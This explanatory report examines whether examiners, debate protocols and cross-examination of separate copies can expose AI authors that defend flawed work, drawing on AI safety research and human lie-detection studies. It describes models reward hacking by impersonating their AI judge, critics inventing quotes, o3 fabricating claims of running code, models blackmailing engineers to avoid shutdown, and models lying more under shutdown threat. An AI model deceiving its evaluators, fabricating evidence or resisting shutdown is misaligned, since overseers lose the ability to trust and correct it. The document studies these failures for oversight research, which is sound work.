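*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest case of an AI author moving from solving problems to fooling a judge. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a judge model supplies the reward. The Google DeepMind researchers trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on difficult mathematics problems. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read each solution and decided whether the final answer was correct. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only for measurement.

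With no opponent, the author first got better at mathematics. Its accuracy on new problems peaked at about 73% and then fell, while its reward kept rising. It began to write comments that impersonated the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments, and by 60% almost all did. It also used authoritative language and declared some problems flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

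This order of events fits the idea that training favors whichever improvement is easiest at the time. The model could still gain reward early on by learning mathematics, and later it gained more by influencing the judge. Kenton and colleagues say they have no detailed explanation for the timing. A developer without the correct answers would have seen only the rising reward and would not have known when to stop training.

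The researchers then added a critic, which earned more reward when the judge rejected the author's solution. The same model played both author and critic. Accuracy peaked at about 75% and stayed near that level instead of falling. Training on the correct answers reached 77%, so adding the critic recovered about 45% of the difference between training without it and training on the correct answers. The researchers consider the lasting accuracy more important than the small gain at the peak.

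The critic learned to game the judge as well. In early trials with no word limit, it wrote at length and won on almost every problem, apparently because the judge favored long criticism. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, though they left less room to explain a subtle error. The researchers told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but this had little effect. The reward favored objections, and by late in training the critic rarely conceded that a solution was correct.

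Other attempts to help the judge produced worse results than giving the author no opponent. When the judge compared two solutions at once, the author learned to exploit the judge faster. When the researchers required solutions in numbered steps, accuracy peaked lower and fell quickly.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested critics on programming and logic tasks. The critics helped only when they were better at recognizing correct answers than the judge was on its own. Kenton and colleagues also cite a concurrent experiment by Wells and others in which accuracy rose but the critic increasingly misled the judge with spurious objections.

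### How close these experiments come to a defense

None of these experiments trained an author on the answers it gave when an examiner questioned it about its own finished work.

| Experiment | Pressure on the author | What it defended | What it had to respond to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, consultancy | Selection of answers | An assigned answer | The judge's questions |
| Kenton and colleagues (2024), open consultancy | None | An answer it chose | The judge's questions |
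| Arnesen and colleagues, consultancy | Training | An assigned answer | Nothing |
| Wen and colleagues | Training | Its own answer or program | Nothing |
| Wei and colleagues | Training | An assigned side in a trial | The juror's replies |
| Kenton and colleagues (2026), with rebuttal | Training | Its own solution | A critic's objections |

The last experiment comes closest to training authors to pass questioning. In it, the author solved a problem, the critic objected, and the author replied before the judge decided. Training rewarded both the solution and the reply, so the author was trained to answer challenges to its own work, although these were objections from an opponent rather than questions from an examiner.

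The researchers tried the rebuttal with a deliberately weakened judge, which could not reason privately and had to answer in fewer than 50 words. The trained authors' replies were thoroughly performative, with bold type, capital letters and accusations against the critic. The critic invented quotes and falsely claimed that the author had misread the problem.

Yet the authors' mathematics held up better with a rebuttal than with a critic alone, and much better than with no critic. The judge also remained better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. A plausible explanation is that real errors were easy for the critic to attack, so correct solutions were still rewarded even though both sides were also learning to bluster. With the normal judge, adding a rebuttal made no difference because the critic alone already kept the judge reliable.

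Another test in the same study shows that training can also push an author toward sound work. The researchers instructed the author to give wrong answers, which it did at first, sometimes revealing the instruction. As training continued, it stopped following the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as an author not given it. Solving the problem was apparently an easier way to win here than defending a deliberate mistake.

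Persuasive errors are easier to detect in mathematics problems with a single final answer, because a critic can point to a skipped step and a judge can sometimes work out the answer. Kenton and colleagues warn that such errors may be much harder to detect where correctness is ambiguous. For example, the footbridge board could not learn from rereading the calculations whether a site brief is still current.

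### Invented actions and correct definitions

AI models have already defended false accounts of their own work. In 2025, the research lab Transluce examined a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3. The model could not run code in those conversations, but it often claimed that it had, and when users questioned the claim, it invented further details to justify it. This is close to a real defense, because users were asking the model about work it claimed to have done itself.

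Users reported similar inventions after the model's release, some of which appear in *o3 Is a Lying Liar*, by the blogger thezvi. One user who was looking for oatmeal said o3 claimed to have made several phone calls in eight seconds. Another asked for sources and got a list that included private chats and in-person conversations. A third said the model admitted the invention when questioned instead of defending it.

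These cases show that an AI author can fabricate evidence about its own process, but not that training on questions caused it. Training that rewards a good-looking result could produce the same behavior without any questioning, as could imitating people who really do make phone calls. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early method for training models to report such shortcuts.

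A model can also give good answers without being competent, even when it invents nothing. Mancoridis and colleagues coined the term "Potemkin understanding" in 2025 for cases in which a model explains a concept correctly but cannot use it as someone who understood it would. In one of their examples, a model correctly explained a rhyme scheme in which alternate lines rhyme. When asked to complete a poem in that scheme, it chose a word that did not rhyme, then recognized that the word did not fit.

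A person who explains a rhyme scheme correctly can nearly always find a rhyme, so someone examining people can safely ask only for the explanation. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that this inference fails for models whose mistakes differ from people's. They didn't select or train models to pass questioning, so their experiments reveal a weakness that such selection or training could exploit, but don't show that it does. An examiner can reduce the problem by asking the author to apply what it has explained, for instance by recalculating the girders for a different load.

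### Training on questions like the test

A developer might respond to a failed defense by training the author on questions like the ones it got wrong. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, found a limit to this approach in a different setting. Researchers at Anthropic had earlier placed AI models in fictional ethical dilemmas, where some took harmful actions such as blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues tried several ways to train this behavior out of Anthropic's model Claude.

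Training a model on cases like those in the test improved its test scores but not its results on separate audits. Training on quite different examples, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave thoughtful advice, improved test scores just as much with about 1/28 of the data. It also improved the model's results on a broader automated assessment of its behavior.

The two kinds of training resemble the footbridge engineer's choice between memorizing a stock answer and recalculating the girders. The comparison with a defense is only an analogy, because the test measured how a model behaved in invented situations, and nobody questioned the model about its work.

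If a developer trained an AI author on a bank of defense questions, the author's scores on that bank would rise whether it learned stock answers or learned to do better work. To find out which, the developer would have to test it on a different kind of question left out of training, or check the work directly.

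## Do unexpected questions defeat a prepared author?

Unexpected questions defeat an author who relies on memorized answers and improvises badly. They are much less effective against an author who improvises well, unless the examiner can check the improvised answers. Psychologists have tested such questions on people lying about where they had been or who they were. In one large trial, trained airport staff caught about two liars in three, but in another experiment the questioners did no better than guessing.

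### What surprise is worth

Suppose an author has stock answers for a share c of the questions an examiner is likely to ask. On any other question the author improvises, and the examiner accepts the improvised answer with probability g. If the author has to pass all k questions, and the result of each is independent of the rest, the chance of passing is

(c + (1 − c) × g)ᵏ.

The table gives the result for eight questions, with invented values of c and g.

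| Share of questions covered by stock answers | Poor improviser (g = 0.3) | Good improviser (g = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 56% | 92% |
| 50% | 3% | 66% |
| None | Under 0.01% | 43% |

An examiner who cuts coverage from 90% to 50% stops nearly all poor improvisers. Good improvisers still pass two-thirds of the time, and would pass 43% of the time with no preparation.

Asking more questions helps only slowly. Reducing the good improviser with half coverage to a 3% chance of passing would take 68 questions. An honest author who answers each question acceptably 99% of the time would fail about half of the defenses of that length.

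The independence assumption matters a lot. Suppose the poor improviser has covered 90% of the questions on some topics and 10% on others, and the examiner spends the whole session on one topic. If both kinds of topic are equally likely, average coverage is still 50%, but the chance of passing rises from 3% to 28%. An examiner can reduce the effect of a lucky choice of topic by spreading the questions over many topics.

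The value of g also depends on the examiner, since one who knows the topic will reject more improvised answers.

### The restaurant experiment

Someone who remembers an event should find a surprising question about it easier than someone who has to invent an answer. *Outsmarting the Liars* (Vrij, Leal and colleagues, 2009) tested this on 40 pairs of students. Half of the pairs had lunch together in a restaurant. The other half took two £5 notes from a purse and then had ten minutes to prepare the alibi that they had been at such a lunch. An interviewer who did not know which pairs were lying questioned the partners separately. Students could earn £10 by convincing her.

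*Getting into the Minds of Pairs of Liars and Truth Tellers* (Vrij, Mann and colleagues, 2010) reports how the students said they had prepared. Of the 40 liars, 26 had agreed on a strategy with their partner, compared with 12 of the 40 truth-tellers. Eight liars had decided what they would say they ate and drank, but only three had discussed where they sat. Four had decided to be vague so that they would not contradict each other.

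The interviewer began with questions the students could easily have predicted, such as what they did in the restaurant. She then asked about places and times, such as where the nearest other diners sat and which partner finished eating first. She also asked each student to sketch the restaurant's layout. The students said afterward that the questions about places and the request for a drawing had surprised them.

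Vrij, Granhag and colleagues, in a review also called *Outsmarting the Liars*, report that the overlap between partners' answers to the expected questions separated lying pairs from truthful ones no better than chance. Overlap in their answers to the unexpected questions correctly classified up to 80% of pairs, because the liars' drawings and answers about places matched less well.

That figure comes from comparing two people's answers, and most defenses have only one author to question. Drawings can also help with a single person. In another experiment in the same review, 31 people played secret agents who collected a device from a contact, and 16 of them lied about where this had happened. When asked to sketch the place, 12 of the 15 truth-tellers drew the contact, but only 2 of the liars drew the person they claimed to have met. Spoken descriptions separated the groups less well, with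 8 truth-tellers and 2 liars mentioning the contact. People can mention an object without saying where it was, but to draw it they have to choose a position.

The footbridge board could likewise ask the engineer to sketch the area around the bridge and mark where the crowds will come from. The honest engineer with the outdated brief would leave out the stadium, and anyone who knew about it would notice. The engineer hiding the stadium would have to draw it or leave a visible gap.

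### When the interviewer has to decide

Vrij's 80% did not depend on interviewers' impressions of the people they questioned. Parkhouse and Ormerod tested whether unexpected questions also help interviewers judge correctly for themselves in *Unanticipated questions can yield unanticipated outcomes in investigative interviews* (2018).

Sixty students did a task that involved fetching box files from a room on a remote side of their campus. Another 60 read the instructions, looked at the map and had five minutes to prepare a false story about having done it. Ten trained doctoral students each interviewed 12 people, using a fixed list of ten questions. The first five questions were always general. The last five were either general, about how the person planned the task, or about places and times, such as where the boxes stood in relation to the door.

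In a second experiment, 111 visitors to a university open day read transcripts of the last five questions and answers and decided who was lying. The table shows how often each group was right.

| Last five questions | Interviewers, about truth-tellers | Interviewers, about liars | Readers, about truth-tellers | Readers, about liars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 75% | 20% | 60% | 43% |
| Planning | 60% | 40% | 58% | 58% |
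| Places and times | 75% | 55% | 67% | 70% |

The interviewers were right 54% of the time overall, which is not reliably better than chance. Readers did clearly better than chance on places and times, with 68% correct.

The contrast between interviewers and readers is weaker than it looks, because interviewers who asked about places and times were right 65% of the time, close to the readers' 68%. They conducted only 40 such interviews, so their true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 80%, while the readers made 222 judgments on these questions, enough to rule out luck. The surprise was also mild, since students rated the general questions 4.11 and the other two kinds 5.36 on a scale from 1 (completely expected) to 7 (completely unexpected). Even the "expected" questions were not very expected.

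Still, the experiment gives little support to the usual explanation for why the technique works, that surprise makes an interview harder for liars but not for truth-tellers. Unexpected questions raised difficulty ratings by about the same amount in both groups, though liars did find the interviews harder (4.47 out of 7, against 2.32 for truth-tellers). An examiner who treats visible struggle as a sign of deception may therefore fail honest authors too.

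The kind of question seems to matter more than the surprise, since students rated both kinds of unexpected question about equally surprising. One planning question asked what the person would have done if the main door had been locked. Someone who had never gone near the door could work out an answer, whereas remembering where the boxes stood requires having seen them. Parkhouse and Ormerod suggest that planning questions may even provide a liar with the framework for a plausible answer.

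Many questions in a defense resemble the planning questions. An informed stranger can answer "Why did you choose this method?" by reasoning, but answering "Which results made you abandon the first method?" requires knowing what happened. An author who did the work carefully but got it wrong could easily answer both.

Liu, Granhag and colleagues (2010), in *Can You Remember What Was in Your Pocket When You Were Stung*, also found that adults who watched children answer unexpected questions were no better at spotting the liars than adults who watched them answer expected ones. The study did find a sign of lying in the children's willingness to answer unexpected questions.

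### Pooled results and their critics

Psychologists usually group unexpected questions with other techniques that exploit the mental effort of lying. *A cognitive approach to lie detection* (Vrij, Fisher and Blank, 2017) combined studies of three such techniques: asking unexpected questions, encouraging people to say more, and making the interview harder, for instance by asking for a story in reverse order. Across these studies, the techniques led to correct classifications 71% of the time, compared with 56% for standard interviews.

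Levine, Blair and Carpenter (2018), in *A critical look at meta-analytic evidence for the cognitive approach*, objected that the average combined studies in which people judged who was lying with studies in which a statistical method sorted the interviews by features that researchers had coded. People were right 62% of the time and the statistical methods 78%. Levine and colleagues also found that accuracy in the standard interviews was unusually low, which made the new techniques look better, and that the least reliable data gave those techniques the strongest support. Vrij's team rejected these criticisms in *A re-analysis that supports our main results* (2017), which appeared before the critique reached print, but agreed that the improvement is modest.

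Mac Giolla and Luke (2020) looked only at human judges in *Does the cognitive approach to lie detection improve the accuracy*. Average accuracy was 60%, or 55% after a correction for publication bias (the tendency of journals to publish successful studies), and the corrected figure is compatible with no benefit. Judges who had been told what to look for were right 76% of the time, compared with 52% for those who had not. Mac Giolla and Luke warn that the studies varied widely and showed signs of publication bias. If this difference is real, an examiner should decide what a genuine answer would contain before asking the question.

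The field has other weaknesses. *A Metascientific Empirical Review of Cognitive Load Lie Detection* (2022) examined 24 publications and found their justifications so ambiguous that it is hard to say what result would count against the theory. Kleinberg, Warmelink and colleagues (2018), in *The first direct replication on using verbal credibility assessment*, repeated a study in which ferry passengers described real or false travel plans. Truth-tellers gave more specific times in the original study, but the replication found no such difference.

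Liars may also adapt once they know what to expect. Vrij, Granhag and colleagues argued that unexpected questions should be immune to countermeasures because nobody can prepare for a question they do not foresee, but that is true only while the question stays unforeseen. The restaurant liars worried most about their answers on the layout, so they would know to agree on one next time. *Advancing Lie Detection by Inducing Cognitive Load on Liars* treats rehearsal as the likely response to all techniques of this kind, and Mac Giolla and Luke found little research on how well such responses work.

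A related technique relies on evidence the interviewer already holds. The interviewer first asks an open question, such as what a suspect did on Sunday, and then a specific one, such as whether anyone drove the suspect's car, without revealing that a camera filmed the car. A guilty suspect tends to avoid or deny the fact and so contradicts the film. In a 2006 experiment by Hartwig and others, which Vrij, Granhag and colleagues describe, interviewers trained in this technique were right 85.4% of the time, against 56.1% for untrained ones. A board that had the stadium plans could ask the footbridge engineer what else people intend to build nearby before showing her the plans. Her answer would help distinguish an engineer who doesn't know about the stadium from one who is hiding it, and the plans would show that the load figure is wrong in either case.

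### The airport trial

The most realistic test took place at European airports, where the liars had a week to prepare. *Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (Ormerod and Dando, 2015) compared two ways of screening passengers. The standard method had agents look for suspicious behavior such as nervousness, while the new one had them test whether a passenger's account of themselves was true.

Bower describes the trial in *Right questions could help spot devious air passengers*. The researchers randomly chose 79 of 162 security agents for two weeks of training in the new method. They then sent 204 mock passengers through the airports with false backgrounds. The volunteers had gathered supporting information and practiced their stories with an experimenter. Each received about $95, and twice that for fooling an agent. The agents met only about one mock passenger for every 1,000 real ones, so they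 could not assume that liars were common.

An agent using the new method started with friendly conversation to see how the passenger normally behaved. The agent then asked open questions that were hard to predict and that committed the passenger to a particular account. Next, the agent tested details of that account and watched for a change in behavior. For example, the agent might ask a passenger who claimed to have studied at Oxford how to get from the train station to the university. After up to three such cycles, in about three minutes, the agent decided whether to let the passenger through.

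According to the abstract of *Finding a needle in a haystack*, agents using the new method detected 66% of the mock passengers, while agents using the standard method detected less than 5%. Agents using the new method caught most of the liars even though the liars had rehearsed a cover story for a week.

The trial does not show how much of this success came from surprise. The new method also included rapport, open questions, follow-up and training, and the method it was compared with caught almost nobody. One plausible reason the agents did better than the interviewers in Parkhouse and Ormerod's campus experiment is that the agents could choose each question based on the last answer, while the interviewers had to follow a list. Ormerod helped run both studies, and neither compared fixed questions with adaptive ones.

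Bower also quotes an outside psychologist, Mark Frank, who pointed out that the mock passengers did not have to fear arrest or disgrace, so they may have behaved differently from real smugglers or attackers. Ormerod and Dando sell the method through a company, which gives them a financial interest in the result.

Agents flagged a fraction of 1% of genuine passengers, and nobody knows how many of the flagged passengers were lying. When liars are this rare, most of the people stopped could still be honest, as with the exam for researchers. An airport can handle this by searching the people it stops, but a university that failed everyone it flagged might fail mostly honest people.

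### Examiners that choose predictably

An examiner with regular habits loses the advantage of surprise, because the author can guess the questions. Ipeirotis and Rizakos (2026), in *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI*, found such a habit in an AI examiner at New York University. They used the examiner for the final exam in a course on managing AI products, because many students who handed in good written work could not explain a single decision in it when questioned in class.

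The examiner asked each student about their own project, and then about one of eight business cases from the course. In the first semester, its instructions were to pick the case at random. Between December 12 and 17, it chose the case of Zillow, a property company whose home-buying program the class had studied, in 6 of 7 exams. If the choice had been random, the chance of any case coming up that often would have been about 1 in 5,000. After Ipeirotis and Rizakos removed Zillow from the list, the examiner chose a case on predictive policing in 14 of the next 22 exams.

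Under the coverage model, a student who had prepared only the Zillow case would have been ready for 86% of that week's exams, rather than the 12.5% expected from a fair draw. Students could take the exam at any time within nine days, so those who took it early could have told others which case to expect. Ipeirotis and Rizakos raise this risk but do not report anyone exploiting it.

For the next semester, they used ordinary program code instead of the language model to choose the case. The code drew a random number, matched it to a case and passed the case to the examiner. All eight cases came up across 37 exams, and the most frequent came up in 8 exams, well within what a fair draw can produce.

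Choosing a case at random from a short list still gives only limited protection against rehearsal. The students had studied all eight cases, and a diligent student could prepare for all of them. Only the questions within a case remained unpredictable, because the examiner made them up as it went along.

Two other faults could have helped a student steer the questioning. In the first semester, 31% of the examiner's questioning turns contained two or more questions. Because this was unfair to students, graders were told to score only the parts a student answered, so a student could have answered the easiest part and skipped the rest. A code check that made the examiner rewrite such turns cut the rate to 11%. The examiner also tended to reword a question when a student asked it to repeat one, sometimes changing the question's meaning. Firmer instructions made this less common but did not stop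 it.

Unpredictable questions also make the exam harder for honest students, who need more time to answer a question they could not have prepared for. In the second semester, more of them complained that adaptive questions were unfair because the difficulty varied from person to person. The examiner interrupted students who paused to think, even after Ipeirotis and Rizakos raised the permitted silence from 5 seconds to 15. They now plan to allow 30. One student wrote that the difficulty sometimes lay in "articulating my thoughts under pressure in English".

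In each semester, about two-thirds of survey respondents agreed that the exam tested their real understanding. Ipeirotis and Rizakos go further, claiming that students cannot improvise consistent answers about decisions in work they did not do. Their field report included no group of known impostors, so it does not establish how often an impostor would pass.

Randomness helps in a different way when a competent author is hiding one flaw. Such an author can answer nearly anything well, so surprise achieves little unless a question reaches the flaw. If the flaw lies under one of the 31 items on the JPL review agenda and the examiner picks eight items at random, the chance of picking the right one is 8/31, or about 26%. That is low, but the chance may fall to zero if the author can steer the discussion.

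### Authors that improvise cheaply

The case for unexpected questions rests on the mental effort of lying. Vrij, Granhag and colleagues explain that liars have to invent a plausible story, remember what they have told each person, control their behavior, watch the interviewer for signs of doubt, and hold back the truth. A surprising question adds to this work, so a liar's answers should become less detailed or start to contradict each other.

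Little of this carries over to a language model that types its answers. The model has no posture to control, and it can usually reread the whole session before each reply, so it does not have to remember what it said earlier. Inventing a plausible detail takes about as much computation as reporting a true one. When users challenged OpenAI's o3 about code it had not run, it often invented more details. The users' questions were not scripted for it in advance, but it did not run out of things to say. The AI prosecutors that Wei and colleagues trained also invented more evidence as they became more persuasive.

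In the coverage model, such an author has a high g on any question that needs only a plausible explanation. Training can also raise c. If a developer trained an AI author against an examiner that asked about Zillow in 86% of sessions, the author would gain most of its reward by getting good at answering questions about Zillow.

Honest AI authors may also lack the memories that help honest people answer unexpected questions. A student who ate in the restaurant can recall the room, but a model that has access only to its finished report may have no record of how it produced it. If an examiner asks which alternatives it rejected, the model can admit that it has no record or make up an answer, whether or not the report is sound. An unexpected question about the process would then show whether the model is candid, which is useful to know, but not whether its work is sound.

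Surprise is more useful when the examiner can check the answer. The good improviser in the first table has stock answers for half of the questions and passes 66% of the time. If checking the answers cut g from 0.9 to 0.3, the pass rate would fall to 3%, or to about 15% if the examiner could check only four of the eight answers. Surprise still matters because an author who knew the question in advance could have worked out the right answer or had somebody else do it.

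A checkable question has to test the part of the work that may be wrong. An AI author that correctly recalculates the girders for a different load shows that it can do the calculation, but not that 3 kilonewtons was the right load to choose. To test that choice, the examiner needs to ask where the figure came from and then check the current site plans.

Another way to question a single person is to ask for the same thing twice in different forms, such as a description and then a sketch. Vrij, Granhag and colleagues expect liars to contradict themselves because they remember an invented answer less well than a real event. A model that can reread its first answer doesn't have this problem, so the examiner would have to ask the second question where the model can't see that answer, for instance by asking a separate copy.

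## Can separate copies and binding commitments expose an improvised defense?

Questioning separate copies of an author can expose one that changes its position to suit each question, because a copy that has not heard the later questions cannot adapt to them. This is much less effective against an author whose answers are wrong but consistent. A team at OpenAI devised cross-examination of copies in 2019, after finding that a person defending a wrong answer could often avoid defeat, even with an expert opponent and an attentive judge.

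### The OpenAI debates

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate between AI systems, judged by a human. The OpenAI team tested the idea with people in place of the AI systems. In the setup that Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe in *Writeup*, an honest debater defended the right answer to a physics puzzle and a dishonest debater defended a worse one. In one puzzle, an ice cube containing a large air bubble floats in water, and the question is what happens to the water level when the ice melts. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

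The first debates were free exchanges of short statements. The first judges were online workers, who tended to rush. The team then found better judges and let them question the debaters, but the debates still did not work reliably, even when judges spent about an hour on them.

Dishonest debaters avoided losing largely by controlling the direction of the debate. They ignored requests to focus on one part of the argument, claimed that a question was too vague to answer, or repeated their most convincing point in new words. In one exchange, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the density of the ice varied. The dishonest debater stalled by asking what varying density meant and adding a new question. Judges struggled to track which objections a debater had dealt with.

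Some dishonest debaters also set the terms of the discussion by breaking the problem down in a misleading way, then making claims that were individually true but led to the wrong answer. The honest debater ended up attacking this account instead of presenting a better one.

The team responded with stricter rules. Both debaters presented their arguments at the same time, each in two to four claims, and then objected to each other's. A debater could concede an objection or challenge it. One challenged objection became the subject of the next round, and the team let the dishonest debater choose which one to make the test harder. This continued until the judge had only a narrow claim to decide, and whoever won that claim won the debate.

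These rules exposed a problem with ambiguity. Each argument could have only 250 characters, which left little room to define terms. In a puzzle about an iceberg with air inside it, one debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but that need not make the water spill. If it means the ice and the air together, more displacement would make the water spill, but the displacement does not increase. The debater could use whichever meaning suited the latest objection. Explaining this to the judge took space and attention and did not work reliably.

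### Questions for an earlier copy

Cross-examination stops a debater from waiting until later to choose what a statement meant. The protocol saves a copy of each debater whenever it makes a statement, and the opponent can later ask that copy what the statement meant. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument is under attack, so it can't tell which meaning would help. The opponent can then quote the copy's answer to the judge.

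Barnes and colleagues illustrate this with prime numbers. There are eight primes up to 20, but the dishonest debater claims nine. The dispute narrows to the primes up to 10, where the debater claims five and there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). To defend five, the debater divides the range and claims three primes up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10".

| Meaning of "between 5 and 10" | Primes in the range | Is the claim of two correct? | Can the debater add the two counts? |
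|---|---|---|---|
| Includes 5 | 5 and 7 | Yes | No, because both counts include 5 |
| Excludes 5 | 7 | No | Yes |

Neither meaning supports the whole argument. Without cross-examination, the debater can include 5 when the honest opponent attacks the count and exclude it when the opponent attacks the addition. A copy saved before either attack has to choose without knowing which is coming. Here the copy answers that the phrase means greater than 5 and at most 10. The opponent then attacks the count, and the judge only has to check whether there is a second prime in that range. If the copy had included 5, the opponent would have attacked the addition instead. If the copy gave different answers when asked repeatedly, the opponent could show the judge the contradiction.

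The same method would work on an AI author that designed the footbridge. Suppose it argues that the design load covers normal use, and that a bridge designed for normal use is suitable for the site. If normal use excludes crowds from the stadium, the first claim may be true but the second is false. If it includes them, the first is false. The board can ask a copy of the author what "normal use" means before revealing which claim the board doubts.

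Since people cannot be copied, the OpenAI team suggested two substitutes. Debaters could replay part of the debate when an opponent's answer surprised them, though this requires good faith. Or each debater could have a partner who waits outside, reads the debate only up to the disputed statement, and then answers the question. A human engineer can also make a binding commitment by defining "normal use" in writing before the board tells her what it will examine.

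Barnes and colleagues thought that cross-examination helped in practice. They based this on several examples, not on a measured improvement in judges' accuracy.

### Why isolated provers are harder to fool a checker with

Computer scientists have studied a mathematical version of this problem, in which an untrusted prover tries to convince a checker with limited time. Suppose the prover falsely claims that a certain map can be colored with three colors so that no two neighboring regions match. If the checker asks about only a few scattered regions, the prover can usually improvise by choosing a color for each one that fits the earlier answers.

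Now suppose the checker has two copies of the prover that cannot communicate with each other. It picks a border at random, asks the first copy for the colors on both sides, and asks the second copy for the color on one of those sides, also chosen at random. The checker rejects the claim if the first copy gives both sides the same color or if the two copies disagree.

The second copy hears only the name of one region, so its answers amount to a fixed table with one color per region. Since three colors are not enough, at least one border in that table has the same color on both sides. When the checker picks that border, the first copy has to name two different colors, so it must contradict the table on at least one side. The checker has at least a 50% chance of having asked the second copy about that side. For a map with m borders, the chance of catching the provers in one round is therefore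 at least

1 / (2m).

With 100 borders, this is only 0.5%, but after 1,000 rounds with fresh copies it rises to more than 99%. The two copies can agree on any plan beforehand, but neither can change it in response to a question that only the other hears.

A checker could read the full coloring of a map this small. Isolation matters more when the table of answers is too long for anyone to write down. The general theorem handles such tables by encoding the answers so that a single error affects many entries, which makes the error easier to find by sampling.

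Theorists measure the gain by the class of problems that a fast checker can verify. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Ordinary debate can verify only problems in PSPACE, because a computer could find the rightful winner by trying every possible exchange, keeping only one transcript in memory at a time. NEXP contains PSPACE and also includes problems whose solutions may be exponentially long, such as a coloring of a map with more regions than anyone could list. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, place a single prover in PSPACE and two provers in NEXP. Barnes and colleagues found that adding cross-examination also extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP.

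### Knowing as the ability to answer different challenges

A related idea from cryptography, the proof of knowledge, defines "knowing" precisely. In such a proof, a prover convinces a checker that it knows a secret without revealing it. Schnorr's identification scheme, a standard example, proves knowledge of a secret x in three steps.

1. The prover picks a random number r and sends it in a sealed form that nobody can read and the prover cannot change.
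2. The checker sends a random challenge, c.
3. The prover replies with s = r + c × x.

To seal a number, the prover raises a fixed number g to that power, using a kind of arithmetic in which this is very hard to reverse. The checker already has the sealed secret, gˣ, so it can test whether

gˢ = gʳ × (gˣ)ᶜ

without learning r or x.

An impostor who guesses the challenge correctly can prepare a commitment and a reply that pass, much as an author prepares a stock answer. But correct replies to two different challenges after the same commitment would reveal the secret x. If r is 3 and x is 7, the replies to challenges 1 and 2 are 10 and 17, and their difference is 7, which is x. The real scheme keeps only remainders after dividing by a large number, so the size of a reply reveals nothing. A prover therefore counts as knowing x if someone could recover x by returning the prover to the point just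 after its commitment and giving it a different challenge.

An examiner can only imagine returning a human prover to the moment after committing to a position, but can do this with an AI author by saving its state at that point and putting different questions to separate copies. An author that has prepared for one line of attack may fail when a copy faces another.

In Schnorr's scheme, two good replies yield the secret by subtraction, but no such formula can extract understanding from an author's answers about a footbridge. Two compatible answers about crowd loads only suggest that the author has a stable position.

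### Where the assumptions fail

The map test works because a false claim about three colors always leads to a contradiction somewhere, but most false claims in essays and plans do not. For example, an author can cite the old site brief for the footbridge's load figure and answer every further question consistently with it. The full table of answers contains no contradiction because they all agree with the brief, even though its figure is wrong.

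The theorems about interactive proofs also need a precise definition of a correct solution. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) discusses laws and contracts, where correctness depends on human judgment and a misplaced comma can cost millions. It notes that the main theorems are false when a checker can consult human judgment only as a black box, getting verdicts without any rules for how people reach them. Efficient checking is still possible then if the provers compete, as in a debate.

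Code falls between mathematics and essays. If a program has an exact specification, a checker can compare the author's claims with it. But often the specification is partly in ordinary language and relies on unstated knowledge of the world. Hammond and Adam-Day use such a programming task as their running example, and suggest that a checker could compare one prover's answers with those of a second, independent prover. The comparison could reveal disagreements about what the code does, but not a requirement that both provers missed.

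The step to NEXP also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and colleagues further assume that the honest and dishonest debaters have the same knowledge because they are copies of one model. Even copies might know different things, because one could build an argument while the other works on something else.

### When copies agree or disagree for the wrong reasons

Agreement between copies is weaker evidence than agreement between people. The lying partners in the restaurant experiment each had to invent details alone. Two copies of a model have the same weights and often the same history, so they will usually invent the same details if the software always selects the most likely next word. An examiner therefore learns more by asking the copies different questions whose answers have to fit together.

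In *Lying to Win*, Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues (2026) told a model to choose one object secretly from a list of three to five and to keep to that choice while it answered yes-or-no questions. Each reply recorded the chosen object in a hidden field. The researchers then split the conversation into parallel copies, assigned each copy a different object, and asked whether that object was the chosen one. Exactly one copy should have answered yes. They counted it as deception if every copy answered no.

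| Model | No penalty | Told that a "yes" loses the game | Also told that losing means shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 1.3% | 26.7% |
| Qwen3 235B | 0% | 0.3% | 42.0% |

Each "no" would have seemed plausible in a single conversation, but the answers could not all be true. The test is close to cross-examination of copies, but it requires a short list of options, exactly one of which is right, and an examiner cannot list every possible reason for choosing a load figure. The models are also old by the standards of late 2026, and the experiment does not show whether a model trained against such a test would learn to pass it.

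Copies also tend to share blind spots. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, gave AI reviewers 30 pieces of work containing 150 planted errors. Two reviews by the same model in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors, and replacing one of them with a review by a different, top-tier model raised that to 56.7%. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the top-tier model, so the gain may have come from that model's ability rather than from using two different models. Reviewing also differs from defending one's own work, but the results give an examiner some reason to put a few of the questions to another model.

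Disagreement can mislead too. Two honest copies may disagree about whether a design is "robust" because one is thinking of storms and the other of crowds. If honest copies gave compatible answers to a vague question 95% of the time, they would disagree at least once in 64% of defenses with 20 such questions. An examiner who failed every author whose copies disagreed would reject most of the honest ones.

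The OpenAI rules made this problem worse by letting a debater ask a copy the same question about ten times and show the judge only one of the answers. If an honest copy gave a careless answer 5% of the time, ten attempts would produce at least one careless answer about 40% of the time. Showing the judge all ten answers could reduce the danger, because the judge could then distinguish one odd answer from an even split.

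### One language model questions another

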